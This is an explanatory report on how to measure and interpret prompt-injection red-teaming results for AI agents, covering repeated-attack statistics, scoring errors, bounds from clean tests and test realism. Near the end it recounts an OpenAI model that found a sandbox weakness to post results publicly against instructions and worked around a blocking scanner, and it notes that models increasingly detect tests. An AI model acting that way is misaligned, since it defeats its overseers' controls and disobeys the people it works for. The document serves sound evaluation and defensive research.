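Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn, because real attackers rarely know so much about the conversation. This argument is reasonable about attackers' knowledge but less convincing about their skill, since the rates average over everyone's attempts, including beginners' first tries and experts' experiments. A skilled attacker who keeps using what works could do considerably better than the average, even with less information. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against reading the rates as measures of security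 in real deployments.

The competition has since become a regular event, with rounds up to August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, says Gray Swan has also organised a three-week public bounty for attacks on "production agent harnesses", the software in which companies run their agents. The bounty's results are closer to what an organisation needs to know, because earlier rounds tested models in simulated environments rather than any organisation's full set of controls.

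### Repetition

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A company that can tolerate a 5% chance of any success in 100 attempts needs a success rate below about one in 1,950 per attempt. When the success rate is low and the attempts are few, the chance of at least one success is close to the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, so halving either one roughly halves the risk. At the invoice company's permitted rate of one in 1,000, an attacker who can send only ten messages before somebody notices has a 1% chance of getting at least one payment, compared with 63% for one who can send 1,000. A monitoring rule that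 blocks suspicious senders can therefore reduce the risk as much as a far better model, provided the attacker cannot change address.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but measurements show that this is wrong for agents. The table compares three published results with the formula's prediction. Two come from system cards, the reports AI developers publish about their own tests of a new model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 figures, which come from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. VentureBeat reports the Opus 4.6 figures, which come from tests of an agent that operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

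| Model and source | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

Repetition helped the attacker a great deal in all three cases, but less than the formula predicts, probably because the average success rate hides large differences between goals. Suppose an attacker has 100 possible goals, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success on ten of them and no chance on the other 90. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts per goal the attacker has reached about 10% of the goals, not the 63% the formula predicts. CAISI found such differences among its five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files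 and demanding a ransom.

This is only partly good news for a defender, because an attacker does not need all 100 goals and will concentrate on the ten that can work. An attacker who adapts between attempts can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because they learn from each failure. An owner should therefore ask for the success rate on each goal, measured at the number of attempts the stated attacker could make, instead of calculating it from a single-attempt average.

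### Recent figures from system cards

The published figures have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, citing Anthropic's 24 July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, reports that no attack on a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported similar or better results than Opus 5 on all its prompt-injection tests, but Anthropic added that the newer model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

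Outside tests allow some comparison for Google and OpenAI models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's successful attacks, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part. On the benchmark that Anthropic used for Opus 4.5, The Decoder reports attack success rates as high as 92% for competitors including Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are better evidence of how much developers differed at the time than of how well the models a company would buy today resist attack.

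The same model's results can also vary widely between environments. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any safeguards. In the graphical interface, attackers succeeded by the 200th attempt 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on. A company whose agent clicks through web forms would badly underestimate its risk if it relied on the coding result. None of these tests included the company's own permissions, filters and approvals, so a system card describes only one component of the company's controls.

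### Why two success rates often cannot be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of products by attack success rate tell us little about which is safer. The paper treats the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack and the definition of success. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its own probability accurately. Red-team reports contain comparisons much like setting two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on an old one, which medical researchers would not do.

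Researchers often compare attack methods using a different number of attempts for each. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two ways of attacking a chat model, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The original researchers had generated 392 responses to each request with the first method and selected the most promising one, but had generated only one response with the second. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the gap could have come largely from the difference in attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, with no attack method, to an older model 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best specialised method in an earlier study had scored 88%, though that study used a different judge to score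 responses.

The goals can also differ in how harmful they are. One widely used collection contained ten supposedly prohibited requests about political activity. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against OpenAI's policy, one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on those ten would mostly show that the model answers reasonable questions. An agent test has the same problem if it gives equal weight to sending a harmless email and stealing a customer database.

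Then there is the judge, usually another AI model. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected result is:

Measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Low rates are especially sensitive to false alarms. If the true rate is 0.5% and the judge recognises every real success but also counts 1% of failures as successes, the measured rate is about 1.5%, and two out of three reported successes are actually failures.

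Finally, the attackers may differ in how much practice they have had. The organisers of the 2025 competition added OpenAI's o3 late, after participants had practised on other models for weeks, and they caution that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3.

Measured per individual attempt, the success rate hardly changed between the two competitions, moving from 3.4% to 3.2%. The published rates look like a fourfold improvement only because they use different denominators. The organisers of the 2025 event divided successes by user sessions and reported an average of 12.7%, while Dziemian and colleagues divided by attempts, which gives 3.2% over the whole competition. The per-attempt rates do not show that progress stopped, because the models and scenarios had changed and the later attackers usually had to hide what they had done.

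Comparisons within one well-designed test are much safer. Dziemian and colleagues gave the models random names for each participant, so a model's reputation could not influence the attacks, and most models faced a similar number of people. Their ranking of the 13 models is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage in it. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an October 2026 study of 14 models that combines adaptive attacks with a design that isolates one variable at a time, which is the right approach for finding out why two results differ.

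The software around the model is one of the variables to isolate. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, August 2026) reports research by the security firm Lasso, which found that this software can influence red-teaming performance as much as the underlying model does. If the invoice company changes its agent's software but keeps the model, it should not assume that last year's success rate still applies.

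### Automated and human red teams

Programs can now play the attacker, and their main advantage is speed. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses from more than 45 types of attack, runs them and writes up the results. The three authors, who all work for the tool's maker, Dreadnode, say it reduces weeks of work to hours. Most of the saving comes from preparing the test, which they say takes operators longer than the probing itself. Still, the claim is plausible, and a company that updates its agent every two weeks cannot wait weeks for each test.

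Automation also makes a test repeatable. The same program with the same settings can attack the old and new versions of an agent, whereas human testers remember what worked last time. The program can also run hundreds of thousands of attempts, which matters when testing a claim about an event that should happen once in 1,000.

Automated attackers are weak in coverage and scoring. A program that draws on a library of known attacks will search near what people have already found, however well it adapts. The jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's test came from human red teamers who studied one model. Today's programs might have found the same attacks, since AI attackers have improved a great deal since January 2025. None of these studies gave people and programs the same targets, time and budget, so the size of any human advantage is unknown.

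Scoring errors grow with the number of attempts, just as successes do. If an AI judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successes, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 failed attacks. To address this, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* sent every apparent success to a panel of five AI judges and required four to agree. This removes many false successes, but it cannot recover a real success that the original scorer missed, because the panel reviews only apparent successes.

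A human team's results depend on who takes part, and people rarely spread their effort evenly. In the later competition, participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so some were attacked more than others. The 2025 organisers used automated judges for speed and let participants appeal to human experts, which is one way to divide the work between programs and people. For an important claim, people should look for new kinds of failure, and programs should then repeat and vary what they find. A company that can afford only an automated test should limit its claim to attackers about as capable as the program it used.

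### The objection from the unlimited attacker

If a red team may assume any attacker it likes, it can always predict failure, and the company learns nothing about whether to switch the agent on. A sceptic might call red-teaming futile because an attacker with enough skill, time and attempts will defeat any control, and developers partly agree. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem" while announcing the improvements in Opus 4.5.

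The objection is strongest against probabilistic controls, such as filters and a model's training. It is much weaker against access limits, because an agent with no access to the payroll account cannot empty it, however many messages an outsider sends.

For the probabilistic controls, the company needs to know whether a stated threat, such as a competent criminal with four weeks and 1,000 messages, could obtain €900 by fraud often enough for the losses to outweigh the agent's benefits. It does not need to prove that nobody could ever do so, which would be impossible. A bank's treasury and a small firm's invoice desk face different criminals and should choose different limits.

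An owner may choose a conveniently weak attacker. A company that assumes an amateur sending ten messages can pass almost any test, and its report will be accurate but nearly useless. The assumptions about the attacker should therefore be based on what a thief could gain and what an attempt would cost. The report should state them next to the result, so that readers who face a stronger attacker can see that the result does not cover them. If a real attacker could easily learn something, such as an approval limit that any supplier could infer, the red team should have that information from the start.

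## What it means when no attack succeeds

Suppose a red team sends the invoice company's agent 1,000 false invoices for small sums over four weeks, and the agent pays none of them. How strongly this result suggests that the company's controls work depends on how many separate chances the controls had to fail and how likely this red team was to break an insecure system.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate answers to both questions. Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, argues that each clean safety test supports a particular claim whose strength anyone can calculate in advance, and rejects the view that such tests are nearly worthless. The paper's examples are benchmarks for language models, such as collections of harmful requests, and it doesn't test any agents or security controls. The formulas still apply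 to an agent if a "trial" means one independent attempt to break its controls and a "failure" means the attempt worked.

### The highest failure rate a clean test allows

A clean result does not show that the failure rate is zero, because a rare failure may simply not have come up. By the formula for repeated attacks, n independent trials with a true failure rate of p show no failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

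Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 trials, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, the bound is 0.57%, or one failure in 174. For 2,100 trials, it is 0.14%, or one in 701. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this shortcut, known as the rule of three, in a medical journal in 1983.

The 0.57% figure is a 95% confidence bound. If the true attack success rate were above 0.57%, fewer than one in 20 such tests would have no successful attacks. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.57%, because that probability would also depend on what people knew about the system before the test.

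If the invoice company's 1,000 attempts were independent, the bound is 0.30%. The company claimed at most one small fraudulent payment per 1,000 attempts, or 0.10%, so the test can't establish that claim even though no attack succeeded. Establishing it would take about 3,000 clean attempts. No number of clean attempts can establish the other half of the claim, that a payment above €5,000 never goes to an unregistered account. That requires a control that makes those payments impossible, such as a payment system correctly configured to reject unregistered accounts.

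The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the same calculation, if those scenarios were a random sample of independent trials, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%.

Developers do not always report such a bound. A table of child-safety results in Anthropic's Opus 5 system card gives one of Sonnet 5's scores as 99.95% with a margin of 0.05 points, and the matching score for Opus 5 as 100.00% with no margin. The margin is probably missing because the usual formula gives zero when there are no failures, which makes the perfect score look certain. Those scores measure refusals in conversation, not attacks on an agent, but the same problem arises when no attack gets past an agent's controls. Readers can't calculate the bound without the number of trials.

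### How often a bad system passes

An owner may care less about the bound than about the risk of false certification, which means passing a system whose true failure rate is above the acceptable level. If a system passes by having no failures in n trials, the probability of false certification is again (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 59% chance of passing a 520-trial test. The table gives more of Kaur's figures.

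| True failure rate | Passes 520 trials | Passes 2,100 trials | Passes 10,000 trials | Trials that keep false certification below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | About 30,000 |

Detecting a failure that is ten times rarer takes a test about ten times as long. A 520-trial test is ample for detecting a failure rate of one in 100 but nearly useless for one in 10,000, because a bad system and a perfect one would both usually pass. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the practical limit and calculates that, for failures rarer than about one in 70,000, even a clean test of that size would not halve the odds that the system is bad. For failures that rare, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

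Two clean results are also weak evidence of which system is better. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares a language model before and after extra training. Typically, 2,000 runs of each version produced no failures, which left it unclear whether the training had made failures rarer. A much larger test showed that it had. Kaur calculates that even when one version has a failure rate as high as 1% and the other fails half as often, it takes about 3,700 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

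The ALE researchers propose a way to estimate the rate of rare failures with fewer trials. They make the failure more common by reversing the change that training made to the model's output scores, measure how often it then occurs, and use the result to estimate the rate in the original model. Kaur accepts that a method that needs fewer trials would move the limit on what a test can establish. But the ALE method requires access to the model's output scores, which a company that rents its model may not have, and it measures failures that occur by chance, without an attacker looking for them.

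### How many trials a test really contains

Red teams rarely produce independent trials. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) illustrates this problem with reading tests that ask several questions about the same passage. The questions about a passage count as one observation if a model always gets them all right or all wrong, and as separate observations if its answers are unrelated. Most tests fall somewhere in between.

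Attack collections have a similar structure, because people write many versions of one idea. If the invoice company's filter catches one false invoice, it will probably catch 24 rewordings of it. The usual correction divides the number of trials n by a factor that depends on the average family size m and the correlation ρ between results within a family:

Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

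With 25 attacks per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A test of 520 attacks then counts as roughly 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur calls this correction approximate and recommends that published bounds use a model in which the failure rate varies between families. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives a bound of about 1.2% with the same figures.

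The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and real values vary widely. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when language models rated the same item ten times. Those ten ratings were worth fewer than two independent ones, so asking an AI judge about the same transcript repeatedly adds very little. In the human preference data in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), correcting for correlation made almost no difference because few judgments shared a prompt. Kaur advises testers to estimate the correlation from their own run or state an upper limit for it. After a clean test, they can only state an upper limit, because identical results contain no variation from which to estimate the correlation.

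The number of trials drops far more in an adaptive test. A red teamer who sends 100 messages, basing each one on the response to the last, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial requires a different person or a freshly started program to begin again without knowing what happened in the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting each message as a trial.

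If the invoice company's red team adapted its messages over the four weeks, the sample size is one, not 1,000. After one clean campaign, the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%, so the controls could still fail in nine out of ten such campaigns. Five clean campaigns lower the bound to 45%. Reaching 5% takes 59, and few companies would pay for that many four-week campaigns.

### Attacks that take several steps

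Testers sometimes start an agent at each step of a long task instead of having it do the whole task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what a record with no successes in such tests means for someone who keeps trying. They were considering tests of whether an agent could carry out a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources, but a fraud that has to get past several controls also consists of a series of steps.

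When no attack succeeds, the meaning of that result depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failed attempt. Suppose a task has four steps, each of which succeeds 1% of the time, and the attacker can make 100 attempts at single steps. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the chance of completing the task is about one in a million. If the attacker keeps each completed step, the chance is 1.8%.

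Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a test with ten failed attempts at each of four steps. They calculate how many attempts a real attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The result is at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but only ten if the attacker keeps all progress. The invoice company could therefore get more reassurance from the same clean test by making failures erase progress, for example by discarding everything a sender has submitted once one message looks fraudulent.

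This calculation assumes that each step of a real campaign is no more likely to succeed than in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. The test does not check this assumption, which would be false if, for example, two steps of a fraud both succeed whenever the same careful employee is away.

### Would the red team have broken a bad system?

Because repeated campaigns are so expensive, a single one has to provide more evidence. Kaur proposes asking how often the same procedure would succeed against a bad system and against a good one.

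Suppose 100 systems have unacceptable controls and 100 have acceptable ones. Red team A breaks 90 of the bad systems and 10 of the good ones, so its clean results come from 10 bad systems and 90 good ones. An owner with a clean result from team A has a 10% chance of having a bad system. Red team B also breaks 90 of the bad systems, but it breaks 85 of the good ones too, which leaves 10 bad systems and 15 good ones with clean results. An owner with a clean result from team B has a 40% chance of having a bad system. The teams have the same attack success rate against bad systems, so that rate alone isn't enough to tell which team's clean result is stronger evidence of acceptable controls.

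The likelihood ratio expresses the difference in one number. If q₁ is the chance that the procedure breaks a bad system and q₀ the chance that it breaks a good one, then for a clean result:

Likelihood ratio = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the stronger the evidence that the system is good. Team A's ratio is 0.10/0.90, or 1/9, and team B's is 0.10/0.15, or 2/3. Multiplying the odds that a system is bad by this ratio gives the new odds. The ratios from several independent clean campaigns multiply together.

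Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the system is bad. One clean campaign by team A provides 3.17 bits, while five by team B provide only 2.92. This comparison is, if anything, generous to team B, because a good system would survive five team B campaigns only about once in 13,000 tries, so hardly any owner would see that result. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean trials to match team A's one campaign, if a bad system fails once in 1,000 trials and a good one half as often.

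A red team can succeed against an acceptable system because acceptable systems are seldom perfect. A campaign of 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success against a system that fails at the invoice company's permitted rate, and a 95% chance against one that fails three times as often. A campaign with no successes would provide almost three bits of evidence that the system is the first kind rather than the second, but a company that required that result would reject a system at the permitted rate nearly two times out of three.

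Scoring errors can have the same effect. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that such pattern-matching scorers miss about 10% of real successes and wrongly count about 30% of harmless replies as successes. On 520 harmless replies, a scorer like that would report about 156 successes, and a person would have to review them to find that no attack had succeeded.

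In Kaur's example of a clean result providing stronger evidence than a single failure, both results suggest that the system is good. The example assumes 520 trials, a bad system that fails 1% of the time and a good one that fails half as often. A clean result then provides 3.78 bits of evidence and a single failure 2.77. The single failure is also reassuring because the bad system should produce about five failures in 520 trials. If the bad system instead fails 0.1% of the time, and the good one still fails half as often, a single failure suggests that the system is bad, and it provides more evidence than a clean result would (0.63 bits compared with 0.38).

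### Positive controls

Kaur's rates of 90%, 85% and 10% are illustrative, not measured. Measuring how often a red team breaks vulnerable systems requires a positive control, which is a system known to be vulnerable that the team attacks in the same way. The invoice company could make a copy of its agent with the filter switched off and an error in the account limits, then give the red team both versions without revealing which is which. If the team can't break the weak copy, its failure to break the real agent is little evidence that the agent is secure. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build reference models that could serve as positive controls, but that almost none report how often their testers succeed against them.

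The closest published example for agents is probably Anthropic's comparison of browser agents with and without safeguards. An automated attacker that adapted over 100 attempts per environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with the newer ones. The attacker sometimes beat the unprotected model, so a weak attacker can't entirely explain the low final rate. But Anthropic did not build the unprotected model to be easy to break, and a red team that beats its positive control only 8% of the time would learn very little from one failed attempt.

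Measuring how often the red team breaks good systems is harder, because it is hard to know that a system is good. Testing a copy of the invoice agent that cannot release payments would reveal false alarms, but it would not show how often the team would break a working agent with an acceptable failure rate. Where testers can't measure how often the team breaks good systems, Kaur recommends using an upper limit, which gives a cautious estimate of how strong the evidence is.

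Both measurements also need many campaigns. Suppose the company uses an automated attacker to save money, and it breaks the weak copy in nine of ten campaigns and a good copy in one of ten. These rates match team A's, but with so few campaigns the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 56% to 99.7% for the weak copy and from 0.3% to 45% for the good one. At the less favourable end of each interval, a clean campaign provides about 0.3 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. Kaur's framework therefore identifies what an owner needs to know, but finding it out is expensive.

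A positive control can also mislead in two ways. It shows that the team can find the kind of weakness somebody planted, which may not be the kind the real system has. The target may also behave differently under test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If the real agent behaves better when it detects a test and the positive control does not, the success rate measured on the control will overstate the red team's chance of success against the real agent, and a clean result will be weaker evidence than the formula gives.

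### How much evidence is enough

The evidence an owner needs depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let L be the cost of using a bad system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a good one, and O the odds, before the test, that the system is bad. The owner should go ahead if the likelihood ratio is no higher than:

Threshold = 1 / (L × O)

Say the invoice company expects to lose €200,000 if it uses weak controls and €20,000 if it delays a sound agent, so L is 10. Before the test, it thinks there is a 20% chance that the controls are weak, or odds of 1 to 4. Without more evidence, it should wait, because going ahead has an expected cost of €40,000 and waiting €16,000. For the company to go ahead after a clean campaign, the campaign's ratio must be below the threshold of 1/(10 × 0.25), or 0.4. A clean campaign by team A has a ratio of 1/9, which reduces the odds to 1 in 36 and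 the expected cost of going ahead to about €5,400, compared with €19,500 for waiting. A clean campaign by team B would not be enough, because its ratio of 2/3 is above the threshold.

Higher stakes require more clean tests. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a delay and who starts from even odds, so the threshold is 1/100. Two clean campaigns by team A give 1/81, which is still above the threshold, so the regulator needs three. With a fixed benchmark, the regulator needs 915 clean trials if a bad system fails once in 100 trials, and 9,204 if it fails once in 1,000. These numbers are higher than the ones for false certification because the bad system is now compared with one that fails half as often, rather than one that never fails.

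The starting odds are a judgment, so people will reach different thresholds. A company that wants to launch can make almost any clean result sufficient by claiming it was already very confident, so it should write down the odds and costs before the test begins.

### When the attacker looks for the weak point

A control's failure rate is an average over a set of attempts. It is more useful for accidents than for attacks, because an attacker concentrates on whatever works. If 520 attacks fail and the next one works every time, the control's average failure rate is about 0.2%, but a criminal who knows that attack will always succeed.

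Kaur gives a mathematical example in which a test can find no failures even though the system nearly always fails in use. In the example, all the failures lie in a region that the test almost never samples but that real inputs almost always come from. A clean result is evidence about real attacks only if there is some reason to think the tested attacks resemble them, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare them with. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports that attack methods differ in how quickly their success grows with more attempts. The method that does best on a single attempt may therefore not be the most dangerous when an attacker keeps trying.

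The likelihood ratio partly avoids this problem because it describes the red team's whole search rather than an average prompt. An owner can then say that a team of this kind would have broken most bad systems but did not break this one. That is useful if real attackers are about as capable as the red team, but it is much weaker evidence about more capable attackers.

Some people doubt that red-teaming should produce numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of it as a "qualitative approach" that can lead to quantitative tests later. This seems right for a small human red team, since nobody has measured how often such a team breaks secure and insecure systems. If the team finds no successful attack, that is still some evidence that the system is secure, but any exact figure for the strength of that evidence, in bits, would be invented.

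Bengio and colleagues are more cautious than Kaur. They write that a failure to identify risks does not mean the risks are low, because bugs often escape detection, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources. They cite a 2023 study of tools for red-teaming neural networks, which is not a measurement of how often red teams miss flaws in agents' controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise says that red-teaming is effective at finding vulnerabilities but sometimes misses them. Kaur's argument is compatible with both, because limited access and resources lower the chance of breaking a bad system, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. But Kaur's calculation covers only the failures the test could detect, while Bengio and colleagues are also concerned with risks that nobody thought to test for.

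### What to report with a clean result

Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields for developers to complete before anyone relies on a clean result. The table shows the fields that matter most for an agent's controls, filled in for the invoice company's automated attacker.

| Field | Invoice company's entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome and attacker | Payment of up to €5,000 to an unregistered account, by an outsider who can only send mail |
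| Procedure | Adaptive automated campaign of 1,000 messages |
| Trial unit | Campaign |
| Independent trials and failures | 1 and 0 |
| Upper bound at 95% confidence | 95% of such campaigns |
| Success against the vulnerable copy | 9 of 10 campaigns (interval 56% to 99.7%) |
| Success against the acceptable copy | 1 of 10 campaigns (interval 0.3% to 45%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 1/9, but as weak as 0.8 on cautious rates |
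| Threshold fixed before the test | 0.4 |

The company can go ahead if it uses the measured rates, but not if it uses the cautious ones. Reporting only "1,000 attempts, no successes" would have hidden that difference. More campaigns against the two test copies would narrow the intervals, and more independent campaigns against the real agent would add direct evidence.

Kaur says that laboratories already have all the data the template needs. That is probably true of the counts, but not of the two success rates, which require additional tests. Even the counts are often missing from published reports. Kaur reviewed nine reports on leading models and found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials. It came from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to a response that the scoring rated more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled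 five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful, so a reader cannot work out how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

The report should also list every campaign the company ran. If a red team has a 90% chance of breaking a bad system in each campaign, and the company runs ten independent campaigns, there is a 65% chance that at least one fails to break it. A company that published only that campaign would appear to have good evidence that the system is secure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that developers' reports can emphasise the defences they tested and leave out attacks they did not run or results that are awkward to disclose. It recommends registering the test plan before the test starts and keeping the results of tests that found nothing.

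## Whether the test resembles real use and stays contained

A clean result describes the system the red team attacked, which may differ from the one the company uses. Suppose the invoice company doesn't want anyone attacking its real payment account, so it gives the red team a copy of the agent with an invented mailbox, forty invented suppliers and a simple payment program that accepts every draft. The red team's findings apply to the real agent only as far as the copy resembles it.

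### What has to match

A test is representative if the tested agent, tools, permissions, data and controls match the ones the organisation will rely on. The attack messages don't have to resemble the organisation's ordinary mail, because nearly all of that mail is harmless and would rarely challenge the controls.

A simplified copy can make an agent look safer or less safe than it is. If the copy's mail tool can't open attachments, an attack in an attachment never reaches the agent, and the test overstates the agent's security. If the copy has no monitoring, the testers may complete an attack that the real company would have interrupted. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes this problem in tests of hacking ability at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI first adapted public hacking puzzles, which were unrealistic, fairly simple and poor at representing defensive monitoring.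 It then built its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges, with several operating systems and defensive software.

Testing a model alone simplifies real use the most. Britain has not made testing before release compulsory, but eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* points out that any law requiring it would have to define what the test covers, such as the base model alone or an agent with its tools, credentials, network access and permissions.

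A test that resembled real use when it was run can also become outdated. If the supplier updates the model, or someone at the company rewrites the agent's instructions, the red team's report describes an earlier version of the agent, so test plans list the changes that require a retest. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that testers can make statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set, but that it is unclear how well a capability shown in one context will carry over to another. The same uncertainty applies to an agent's resistance to attack.

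Limits on time and computing power also affect whether a test resembles real use. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing in a test changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Stopping every run after ten minutes therefore doesn't test how an agent behaves when it works all night.

### Failures that appeared only in long tasks

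OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures of an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Tests before deployment had missed these failures, and staff saw them only during limited, monitored use inside the company.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results from a public research challenge only to an internal chat channel, but the challenge's instructions were to submit them to a public website. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

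In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around it, writing openly that it intended to do so. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time is not enough, because every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The invoice agent could fail similarly by splitting a €30,000 invoice into seven drafts, each below the €5,000 approval limit. A red team that restarted the agent after every draft would not see that the drafts together exceed the limit.

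OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. But a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, because of randomness and because OpenAI could not rebuild the environments perfectly. If a replay shows no unwanted action, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may simply have acted differently.

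This account is good evidence that controls can hold against one model and fail against a more persistent one. OpenAI gives no number of sessions or failures, so a company cannot tell from it how often that happens. It is also not evidence about prompt injection, because no outside attacker was involved. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers should combine testing with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause. This advice is sensible, but it makes the first users and their systems part of the test.

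### Replaying real use before release

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) had described a way to make tests more like ordinary use, called deployment simulation. Researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's last response and have the new model write another. They then count how often the new responses show unwanted behaviour. The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed.

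Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered predictions for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, then compared them with what happened after release. Across all the models it studied, the predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater, and most came from imperfect simulation rather than from changes in what users asked.

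Agents are harder to simulate because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls to systems that keep changing, and repeating those calls on live systems could do damage. OpenAI therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses when it replayed 120,000 of its employees' agent sessions. A separate model then classified sessions as simulated or real. At first, it misclassified simulated sessions as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some systems.

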